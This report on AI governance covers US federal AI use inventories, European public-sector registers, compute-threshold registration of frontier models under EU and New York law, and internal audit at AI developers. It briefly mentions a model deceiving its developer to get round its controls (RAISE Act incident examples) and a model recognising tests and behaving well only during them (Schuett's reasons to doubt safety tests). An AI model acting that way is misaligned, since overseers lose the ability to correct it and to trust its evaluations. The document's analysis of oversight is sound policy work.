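US federal agencies must list their own uses of AI and appoint an officer who keeps the list. President Trump ordered the inventories in December 2020, and Congress required them by law in 2022. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University found that roughly half or more of the agencies they examined had not published an inventory, including some with known uses of machine learning. A year later, the Government Accountability Office told 15 agencies to correct or complete theirs.

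In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ordered each federal agency to appoint a *chief AI officer*. At least 57 had done so by July, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. In April 2025 the second Trump administration replaced the Biden-era rules with two memoranda, one on using AI and one on buying it, but kept the officers and the inventories.

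OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) requires the officer to promote AI throughout the agency, but also to keep the inventory and oversee compliance with the rules on risk. These duties can conflict. An agency may also give the post to its chief information officer, who may have bought the systems the officer oversees. That conflict of interest would normally disqualify someone from serving as a data protection officer.

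The strictest rules apply to *high-impact* uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before use, assess its impact, have someone who did not develop the system review the assessment, and monitor the results. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using systems that fell short.

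The chief AI officer can classify any use as high-impact, but can also waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. The memorandum does not protect the officer from dismissal, although the agency must tell OMB if the post becomes vacant.

### The 2025 inventory

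Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report each system's purpose, outputs, supplier, data and stage of development. An agency can combine common uses, such as transcribing meetings or drafting text, in its report. It may withhold details from the public if the law allows, but not to hide a violation or avoid embarrassment. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to report, and other agencies can leave out national security systems and most research.

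The US federal inventory, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, which rated 445 of them high-impact (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses were in operation or on trial (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026). Most of the others were still in development, and agencies had retired some.

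OMB put the growth in federal AI uses since 2024 at 105%, from 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put it at 69%. Its percentages imply about 2,130 uses in 2024, so OMB probably compared the 2025 total with an earlier, incomplete count.

Even 69% overstates the growth in the agencies' AI use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to report research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, growth from the Brookings baseline would be about 51%.

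An annual inventory also goes out of date quickly. The FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026, but its chief AI officer said in August that it had approved 139, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The FBI said the additional uses would appear in the next inventory. China's algorithm rules, by contrast, give a provider ten working days to file.

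### Who decides what is high-impact

The "principal basis" test gives agencies a lot of discretion. They decided that 110 uses were not high-impact, even though the uses fell into categories that OMB presumes to be. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk status, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of all these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

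Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, but only one classified it as high-impact. PATTERN predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend and has helped determine who is eligible for early release. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She considered it much easier to ask whether AI plays any part.

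In August 2026, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies that résumé screening is generally not high-impact if the deciding official independently reviews the applicants' records, according to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* (2026). Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026) reported that OPM thought agencies had been "overly cautious", though it still expected them to check regularly that their tools work.

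A recruiter who receives 300 applications ranked by an AI tool is unlikely to read the bottom 250 carefully. The agency could still record that a human reviews the applications and classify the tool as low-impact. The tool's inventory entry would then not have to state whether anyone had tested it before use. Under the EU's AI Act, the tool would remain high-risk no matter how carefully the recruiter read the applications.

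### What auditors found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), examined the agency's AI inventory in detail. In December 2024 the IRS published 49 AI uses, while its internal inventory listed 107. Much of this gap could be lawful, because agencies are allowed to withhold sensitive uses and some research.

But the internal inventory was incomplete too. Criminal investigators had left out several contractor-supplied AI tools that gather online information to build cases. The IRS had also omitted the AI that the company ID.me uses to verify taxpayers' identities, because officials did not know that ID.me used AI. Contracts often specify a result rather than a technology, and by May 2025 the IRS had not searched its existing contracts for AI. An AI register that relies on buyers to list their systems will miss those the buyers do not recognise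 as AI.

GAO also found at least one fault in 62 of the IRS's entries. For example, more than a quarter of the listed uses had no stated benefit. The IRS agreed with all of GAO's recommendations, including better quality checks.

The Small Business Administration did not publish an AI inventory until March 2026. It had used AI since at least 2021 and listed 21 uses internally in 2024, according to FedScoop. Officials told GAO they could not determine why the agency had never published an inventory, because staff had left and records were missing.

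Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses in operation lacked some of the required risk information. This is partly because agencies had to publish their inventories in January 2026 but had until April to put the safeguards in place. The FBI had nine high-impact systems in operation in January and had not completed the requirements for any of them. Its parent, the Justice Department, missed the April deadline and had still not posted an updated inventory by August. The public inventory made the delay visible but did not end it, as also happened with public lists of overdue clinical trial results.

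### Did the officers improve the inventories?

In 2023, before the order to appoint chief AI officers, 21 US federal agencies reported 710 uses of AI. By 2025, according to Brookings, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600. The officers probably helped, since someone now had to collect the entries and answer OMB's questions.

Over the same period, however, agencies also used more AI, OMB clarified its instructions in 2024 and again in 2025, and GAO publicly told agencies to correct their lists. Every agency had to appoint an officer at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without officers. A longer inventory is not necessarily more accurate, and the count also depends on the definition of AI. IRS officials had to include even simple regression models, a common statistical method, in 2023 but not in 2024.

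In 2024 the IRS set up a team under a senior official to oversee AI, and the team began reviewing each inventory entry for quality. In early 2025 the IRS cut its staff and suspended these reviews. The official was still in post when GAO found the 62 faulty entries that June. This is only one agency, but it suggests that an officer needs staff to keep an inventory accurate. After agencies were ordered to appoint officers, the Small Business Administration took another two years to publish its first list, which also suggests that the order was not enough.

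### The Dutch and British registers

The Dutch government opened its Algorithm Register in December 2022, after the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm that scored their risk. Unlike in the EU database, registration is voluntary for public bodies, though the government aimed to register the national administration's high-risk systems by the end of 2025. By late 2025 the register had more than 1,000 entries, many for simple rule-based programs rather than AI.

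Judging how complete a register is requires a count of the systems in use. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 public organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these were in the public register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. The register has grown since, so the share may now be higher.

The UK introduced its transparency records in 2021. A record explains why a public body uses a tool, how the tool works and who is responsible for it. In February 2024 the government made the records compulsory for central departments if a tool significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. In November, *The Guardian* reported that the register contained nine records and that no department had added one since the announcement. There were 33 by January 2025, according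 to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

The National Audit Office had already found 74 AI uses in operation among the public bodies that replied to its autumn 2023 survey. Some of those tools would not have needed a record, but the gap between uses and records is too large for that to be the main explanation. Departments faced no fine for ignoring the policy, and busy officials had little reason to prioritise the form.

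Evidence on who reads these registers is scarce. Before the British records began, the research firm BritainThinks held discussions with 36 members of the public for *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021). Participants wanted the information to be available, but few expected to read the details themselves and many hoped that experts would. Researchers at Brookings and reporters at FedScoop have read the American inventory. OMB publishes it as a single data file, which let them compare agencies and spot NASA's jump. A register can therefore be useful even if rejected applicants never open it, as long as researchers and reporters can download and compare its entries.

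### Harmless systems and contested ones

Critics complain that public bodies register their harmless systems and leave out the contested ones. When Helsinki and Amsterdam opened two of the first city registers in 2020, Helsinki's entries were mostly chatbots and library software. In *Dutch Comfort* (2021), Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen argued that such registers can make a city look accountable while its most contentious systems stay off the list. The cities presented their first entries as a start and invited the public to comment. Amsterdam had also included software that helped inspectors find illegal holiday rentals and could harm the people it flagged.

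The complaint is stronger in the UK, where the official register had no record of a model the welfare department used to detect fraud in requests for benefit advances. An internal assessment found that the model selected people of some ages and nationalities for investigation more often than others. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the assessment through a freedom of information request, and *The Guardian* reported on it in December 2024.

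American agencies list many contested systems. Of the Justice Department's entries, 170 (54%) support law enforcement. The FBI's include facial recognition, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. The greater weakness is that the entries for most high-impact systems in operation lack some of the information that would help a reader judge them. The Justice Department also acknowledges that its inventory is incomplete and says that laws and policies restrict what it can share.

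The IRS's investigators left a system off an internal list because, they told GAO, an entry might have inappropriately revealed information to people outside law enforcement. As with police systems in the EU database, secrecy is a reasonable defence for withholding some details, but it is a weaker reason for leaving a system off an internal list altogether. GAO suggested that the IRS put a general description in the main inventory and keep the sensitive details in a separate one. The agency's own AI officials could then check that the tool meets the rules without showing a suspect how it works.

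## Registering frontier developers and training runs

The registers in China and the public sector mostly list systems already in use. A legislature can require developers to register a frontier model much earlier, because training takes months and a thief could copy the model before its release. The law can require registration before training, before release, or once per company.

| When the developer registers | Main example | What triggers the duty | What the public can see |
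|---|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | Notification under the EU's AI Act | A model that passes, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP | A list of models |
| Before release | Proposal by McKernon and colleagues | The release of a model above any of several thresholds | Whether a particular model is on the register |
| Once per company | New York's RAISE Act | Work on a model above 10^26 FLOP by a company with revenue over $500 million | A list of companies |

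### Estimating the size of a run

Suppose a developer plans a chatbot model with 200 billion *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It will train the model on 20 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts the computation at 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to predict what comes next, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is

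6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The run is more than twice the EU's threshold but only about a quarter of New York's.

The rule needs adjusting for a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters, called active parameters, for each token. If the developer's model used 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters for each token, the run would take about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below both thresholds. An authority checking a developer's estimate therefore needs the number of active parameters as well as the total.

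Training also continues after the main run. Developers often use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that led to success. Another 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP of such training, a little over three times the original run, would bring the example model to New York's threshold without adding any parameters.

### The American reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

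President Biden's executive order of October 2023 tried to inform the government about large runs while developers were still planning them. The general threshold of 10^26 FLOP fell to 10^23 for models that developers trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes. Developers had to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned the *model weights*, the file of trained parameters that a thief would need to copy, and how the owner secured them;
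- the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do something dangerous.

The order also required reports from anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. At 40% of its top speed, a plausible rate for training, such a cluster would perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The government could use these reports to learn who was able to do a large training run, even if a developer did not report the run itself.

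In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to make the reports quarterly. A company would have listed its qualifying activities in the past quarter and its plans for the next six months, then answered the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau expected at most 15 companies to meet the thresholds.

McKernon and colleagues preferred updates twice a year, because they thought quarterly reports would put constant administrative pressure on developers and add little. This seems right for models already on sale, whose details change slowly. It is less convincing for planned training runs, because a developer could decide on a 100-day run and finish it between two reports.

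President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the quarterly rule never took effect. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months, and according to McKernon and colleagues, no existing model had reached its main threshold as of September 2024. It therefore left almost no evidence on whether such reports make anyone safer. It did show that a register based on an executive order is fragile, because the next president could end the duty without Congress's approval.

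### Notification under the AI Act

The EU legislated its notification duty and set the threshold ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses *systemic risk*, meaning that its abilities and reach could cause large-scale harm. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission without delay and within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or the provider learning that it will.

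Suppose the example run lasts 100 days at a steady speed. It will pass 10^25 FLOP on day 42, after about 8.3 trillion tokens. The two weeks start much earlier than that, because the developer already knows from its own estimate that the model will reach 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the duty began only on day 42, the developer could wait until day 56, when more than half of the training would be over.

Recital 112 of the Act likewise notes that providers allocate computing power in advance and can therefore know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines ask providers to estimate training compute before the main run and allow a 30% margin of error. For the example model, that gives a range of about 1.7 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The whole range is above the threshold, so the developer could not use uncertainty as a reason to wait.

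The notification must include the information showing that the model meets the threshold. The developer may also argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can accept or reject those arguments. The developer does not need permission to continue training in the meantime. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk if nobody reported it, or if it falls below the threshold but has comparable abilities, for example after a warning from the Commission's panel of scientific experts.

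The public sees much less than the Commission. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. The Act does not require the Commission to publish the notifications, nor does it specify what the list must include about each model. A reader might find the example model's name on the list but not its size or the date its training began.

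The Act generally exempts development before a model reaches the European market, so a company that trains a model only for its own research may never have to notify the Commission. A company that hasn't decided whether to sell its model in Europe could argue that it can wait to notify, although the training and the security risks are the same whatever it decides.

A provider that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had the power to impose such fines since August 2026.

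### Later training, distillation and changes of plan

A compute threshold works best when one company trains one model once, but much development doesn't happen that way. A second company may train the example model further. The Commission's guidelines generally treat that company as the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which here would be 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Without this cutoff, a hospital that spent a few days adapting the model to medical records could inherit the duties of the company that built it.

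New York's rule is less clear. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the state's law on frontier models, counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that a developer applies to an existing model. It does not specify whether a company must count computing power that somebody else used. If so, a bank that downloads a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it for another 2 × 10^24 would pass the threshold after doing about 2% of the total computation. A guide in the National Law Review says that buying or using AI does not by itself make a business a frontier developer, but advises businesses to look more closely at fine-tuning.

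*Distillation* causes the opposite problem. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on answers from a large "teacher" model. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 1% of the computing power used to train a teacher at 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The student may come close to the teacher on many tasks, yet its own training falls far below both thresholds. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the computing power used to generate training data, which would include producing the teacher's answers, but it does not mention the teacher's training.

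Eden (2026) explains in *New York's RAISE Act* that an earlier version of the Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The definition in S. 8828 leaves distillation out. A company that distils its own frontier model is already on the register because of the original model, but a company that distils a rival's model could stay off it.

S. 8828 covers anyone who starts training a model and has used, or "intends to use", enough computing power to pass the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A developer that starts a planned run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP is therefore covered from the first day, even if a fault stops the run halfway. If a developer plans to use 8 × 10^25 FLOP but decides during the run to continue past 10^26, the law applies from the time of that decision.

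Intentions are hard to prove, and a company that wanted to delay could approve its run in stages of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. An authority would need other evidence, such as how many chips the company had reserved and for how long. A register of training runs could help by recording the approved computing power and the date of every increase.

### A register of models before release

McKernon and colleagues would avoid most of these difficulties by waiting until a model is ready for the public. As an example, they suggest that a developer should have to register a model that meets any one of four conditions:

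- at least 10^26 FLOP of training;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data;
- at least 10^12 active parameters;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, combined with training data mainly from a dangerous field, or demonstrated ability to help people work in one.

The dangerous fields include biological weapons and cyberattacks. The example chatbot does not meet the first three conditions, so it would need an entry only if tests showed that it could, for instance, make cyberattacks easier. That last condition could also apply to a distilled model, but only if someone had tested it. The thresholds were set to exclude every model released before 2024, so that developers would not have to file entries for old products.

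Besides the basic facts about the developer and the model, an entry would state whether the model's weights are public. A developer can withdraw a faulty model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall downloaded copies of the weights. The entry would also describe how the developer monitors the model after release and what would prompt it to act. A new version would need a full entry only if it used much more training compute than the largest model in the same family, for example 20% more. If a registered model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a successor at 1.4 × 10^26 would need only its name on the register, while one at 1.5 × 10^26 would need a full entry.

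McKernon and colleagues chose release as the deadline for practical reasons. Before training, a developer cannot report test results or the final amount of computing power used. Many experimental models never reach the public, so early registration would create work for developers and regulators with little benefit. Release also exposes a model to far more people who might misuse it or find its weaknesses.

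They admitted that a model could do harm earlier, if its developer lost control of it during a test or someone stole it. They also pointed out that companies must register new drugs before clinical trials and pesticides before manufacture. They wanted governments eventually to have insight into development too, but thought this would require much more public infrastructure and cooperation from developers.

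Filing before release may still be too late to be useful. The recommendation includes no waiting period, so a developer could register and publish the weights on the same day. An official who later found a serious gap in the entry could ask for more information but could not get the weights back. A short interval between filing and release would help, though it would start to resemble a licence if officials could extend it.

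McKernon and colleagues proposed keeping most of the register confidential, partly because they feared that test results could show criminals how to misuse a model and that the locations of computers could help saboteurs. The public would get a search page that confirms only whether a developer has registered a particular model.

Business customers would use that page to check a model before building it into their products, and would face a fine for using a model that should have been registered but wasn't. Developers could also display an official mark or digital certificate. The customers' duties might begin 6 to 12 months after the register opened, to give them time to learn the rules. McKernon and colleagues did not think it was worth pursuing every member of the public who used a chatbot.

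A customer who finds the name in the register, however, cannot easily tell whether the model answering its requests is the one the developer described to the authorities. Enforcement through customers also cannot reach a large model that a company trains and uses only for its own research, because no buyer will ask for its registration number.

### Notice before training

The authority could learn of such a model only from the developer or from someone who supplies the computing power. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues discussed requiring both AI developers and cloud companies to report large-scale training. Janet Egan and Heim had already proposed a scheme for cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). A cloud company would verify the identity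 of any customer that bought enough computing power for a frontier model and report the riskiest cases to the government, much as banks report suspicious customers.

A supplier's report lets the authority check the developer's own filing against a second source, which the SEC lacked when it relied on Madoff's form. This works only if the supplier is independent of the developer. A developer that trains in its own data centre has no outside supplier to report it, so the authority would need other evidence, such as chip purchases or the site's electricity use.

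Early notice mainly gives the authority time. For the example model, the authority would have more than three months to find testers and ask how the developer protects the weights. It can influence security most during this period, because developers save copies of the model throughout the run, and a thief who takes one on day 80 has most of the finished product. A developer can fix a weak access system far more cheaply before the first copy exists.

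A notice before training could be short, with the developer's name, a contact, an estimate of the computing power, the start date and a description of the security measures. None of this requires test results, so the objection that early information is unreliable applies to only a small part of the notice. The developer could supply test results in a second filing before release. It might also commit to dated limits in the first notice, as sponsors of clinical trials do with their outcomes.

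Developers would still worry about secrecy. The size and start date of a run reveal a company's strategy, and a rival that learned of a much larger run might hurry its own and skip some testing. Keeping the notices confidential reduces this risk, but a collection of secret notices would attract spies. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. An authority can limit the damage from a similar theft by not collecting what it doesn't need, such as the details of training methods, and by asking for a data centre's address only when it plans a visit.

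A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, the requirement would halve three times in two years, so a developer could match an older model trained with 10^26 FLOP using 1.25 × 10^25. The new model would be just above the EU's threshold but far below New York's. Cheaper chips also let more companies exceed any fixed threshold. A register can therefore miss capable small models while filling up with large ones that have become ordinary.

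The obvious solution is to revise the thresholds regularly. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation. New York's is written into the statute, although the office that runs the scheme can recommend changes in its annual reports, which begin in January 2028. If the computing power needed to match a given model halved every eight months, it would fall by almost two thirds in a year, so a recommendation that took the legislature a year to adopt would already be out of date.

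### New York registers companies

New York registers the developer instead of its models, which avoids many of these questions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

*Large frontier developers* must register. These are companies that train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the revenue test replaced an earlier one based on computing power.

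Such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even partly, without a current *disclosure statement*. The text of the law in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to include:

- the company's name and every other name under which it does business;
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in the state;
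- its major owners;
- the names and contact details of a first, second and third contact person.

A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. Of the company's three contacts, the first answers questions from the state, and the other two presumably make it less likely that an urgent call goes unanswered. The section does not require any of them to understand the company's models or check its compliance, so their role is much smaller than that of internal compliance officers.

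The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes ownership or the information changes materially. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contacts. Companies file with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to register.

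Because the law covers development as well as sale, a company that trains its first frontier model in New York must register before training begins. It can then start five more runs without adding anything to the register. A company that trains in Texas may not have to register until it offers the model in New York. As with the German data registers, readers could probably guess much of the public list, since most companies of this size are already well known.

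DIGIT could make the register more informative without a new law. The disclosure statement has to contain "all the information required by the office", which seems to let DIGIT ask about current models and planned runs. Developers might dispute how much that phrase covers, but they would struggle to claim that a list of models already on sale is a trade secret.

### What else the state will learn

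New York's RAISE Act also requires documents about individual models, but developers publish these themselves instead of entering them in the register or a public database. By the time a developer releases a frontier model, it must post a report on its website with the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part.

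Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with DIGIT, a large developer must send the office a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment for models in internal use. The state's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of the quarter, according to the National Law Review. The summaries are confidential. Officials may well learn about a model from them months before its release, but the summaries need not list training runs or include models still in training.

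Developers must also report a *critical safety incident* within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. One example is a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Because of the register, DIGIT will already know whom to call when a report is unclear.

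The rules are weakest for smaller companies. Suppose a start-up has raised $2 billion from investors, earns $50 million a year and trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The model could be as dangerous as one from a large company, but the start-up does not have to register or send the quarterly summaries, so the state may not know that it exists. The start-up must still publish the basic report at release and report incidents. However, the section of S. 8828 that lets the attorney general seek penalties covers only large frontier developers, so the Act has no obvious penalty if the start-up fails to report an incident.

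New York could have required every frontier developer to file its name, address and contacts, and kept the more expensive duties for large ones. The revenue test spares small firms some paperwork, but a company that can afford a training run of this size can also afford to file those details.

### The cost of staying off the register

A large developer that fails to file its statement, or doesn't correct false information in it, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, or 0.073% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million minimum.

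The attorney general can seek much larger penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They apply to a large developer that:

- fails to publish or send a document that the Act requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk;
- does not report a critical safety incident;
- breaks its own published safety framework.

A missing disclosure statement may count as a document the company failed to send. If so, staying off the register for a year could cost a first offender $1.365 million, or 0.27% of the minimum revenue. The EU's maximum fine is at least 3% of revenue, about eleven times that share.

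Registered companies also share the cost of running the scheme, and each company's share could exceed the daily penalty. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million. If a company doesn't register, the state can recover its unpaid share on top of the fine.

These sums are too small to deter a company with billions in revenue, but a well-known developer has little to gain from refusing to register. Its absence from the public list would be obvious, and the form requires little confidential information apart from who its private owners are. A lesser-known company that passes the threshold is more likely to escape notice. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported that the state may take action against companies that fail to register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how.

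New York is still hiring the staff who will look for unregistered developers. Spangler (2026) reported DIGIT's first full-time hire only in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that on 17 November the attorney general announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the Act and has encouraged complaints from industry whistleblowers. An employee who knows the size of a training run could be the state's best source on an unregistered developer. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks.

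### Federal review and federal challenges

The federal government has not created a new reporting duty to replace the one that ended in 2025. An order of June 2026 provides for federal review of models before release, but participation is voluntary. A review can reveal more about a model than a form can, since officials may be able to test it. But the government cannot compile a complete list of frontier models from a voluntary scheme, and developers that expect a bad result have a reason to decline.

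Federal officials have also opposed some state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge them. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* reports that the department has since absorbed the task force into a larger body that coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

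Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces these moves up to 29 November. It describes a Justice Department suit over Colorado's law, which the state rewrote before any court ruled, but no suit against the RAISE Act. Developers that cross the registration threshold face a much lighter burden than Colorado's original duties would have placed on businesses, which may make New York's register a less likely target.

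Congress could weaken the Act more than the task force has. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. New York's release reports and 72-hour deadline clearly fall under those categories, but a list of companies and their contacts does not clearly do so. The register might therefore survive but leave DIGIT with much less to ask the companies about.

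In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed that federal law set only a minimum, so states could keep more protective rules. That version could leave the entire RAISE Act in place, although someone would have to decide which of its rules are more protective. None of these proposals changes the 1 January 2027 deadline.

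## Internal oversight at frontier AI developers

New York's register will give the state three contacts at each large developer, but none of them is required to know whether the company's models are safe. Neither the RAISE Act nor the EU's AI Act requires a frontier developer to appoint an officer with the protections of a data protection officer. Who checks the models internally therefore depends mostly on the developer's own policies, a voluntary EU code and, since September 2026, a voluntary agreement with the White House.

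### The three lines at an AI company

Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot model and must decide whether it is too good at breaking into computer networks to release. Under the *three lines* arrangement, the researchers who trained the model are the first line and run the hacking tests. The second line is a risk team, which sets the score above which the company will withhold the model and challenges researchers who explain away a bad result. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the limit makes sense, whether the researchers ran every test they promised, and whether anyone raised the limit after seeing the score.

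Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that the board needs internal audit, the third line, to report to it directly. Outside directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on how large the risks are.

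Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives four reasons to doubt a developer's own safety tests:

- the company may never have tested for a particular ability;
- results in a laboratory may not predict what the model does in use;
- the people who run the tests often want to release the model;
- most tests record only behaviour, so a model that could recognise a test and behave well during it would pass.

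An auditor who is not a brilliant programmer can still help address the first and third, by comparing the developer's list of tests with the tests other developers run and by sitting in when staff discuss the results. The second and fourth require technical skill, and even the developer's best researchers may not know the answer to the fourth.

The auditor can also check whether the company keeps its published promises. When Schuett wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all committed in their safety frameworks to pause if safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. A pause is extremely expensive, so the staff who would have to recommend one have a strong reason to find the safeguards adequate.

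Schuett's third use for internal audit is as a contact for whistleblowers. An engineer whose manager threatens to fire them for questioning a release could go to the auditors, who do not answer to that manager. The information stays inside the company, which is sensible if the information could help criminals. But if the board ignores the auditors' report, nobody outside learns of the problem.

### The limits of internal audit

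Schuett found no public sign of an internal audit function at any frontier developer, so no study can show what internal audit achieves there. Research in other industries has linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though this may be because well-run companies are more likely to hire good auditors.

Schuett concedes three limits, one of which is that auditors cause delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an auditor would plausibly have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that the delay could also have benefited OpenAI, since a rushed release can be costly. Google's parent company, for example, lost about $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration.

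Senior managers can also informally influence auditors who are officially independent. And few people know both auditing and AI, so a developer must teach auditors about models or teach AI specialists to audit.

Managers' influence seems the hardest of these problems to solve. A company can wait a few weeks and train people, but it cannot easily stop its chief executive from making an auditor's job unpleasant. Schuett recommends using outside auditors in addition to internal ones and expects that the law will eventually have to regulate frontier developers, perhaps by requiring them to have internal audit.

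### What the auditors would examine

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides what internal auditors examine into three levels. At the model level, auditors check whether tests of the model's hacking ability measure what they are meant to. At the level of the surrounding systems, they check, for instance, whether the company would notice someone copying the model's weights. At the governance level, they check whether the right people approved the release and had the right information.

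A model audit gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists and goes out of date quickly as users find new ways round the safeguards. A governance audit costs less and its findings last longer, but it can miss what happens in practice. In 2017 Equifax, an American credit agency, had risk registers and written incident procedures, which might have satisfied an auditor who looked only at documents. But the company had left a known software flaw unrepaired, and intruders used it.

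The company must also choose who does the internal audit. Its own employees know the systems and keep confidential information within the company, but outsiders may not trust them. Some would come from the safety teams and might audit controls they had recently designed. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it may also sell advice to the company it audits, and it needs access to material worth stealing. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. A young company can outsource first. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

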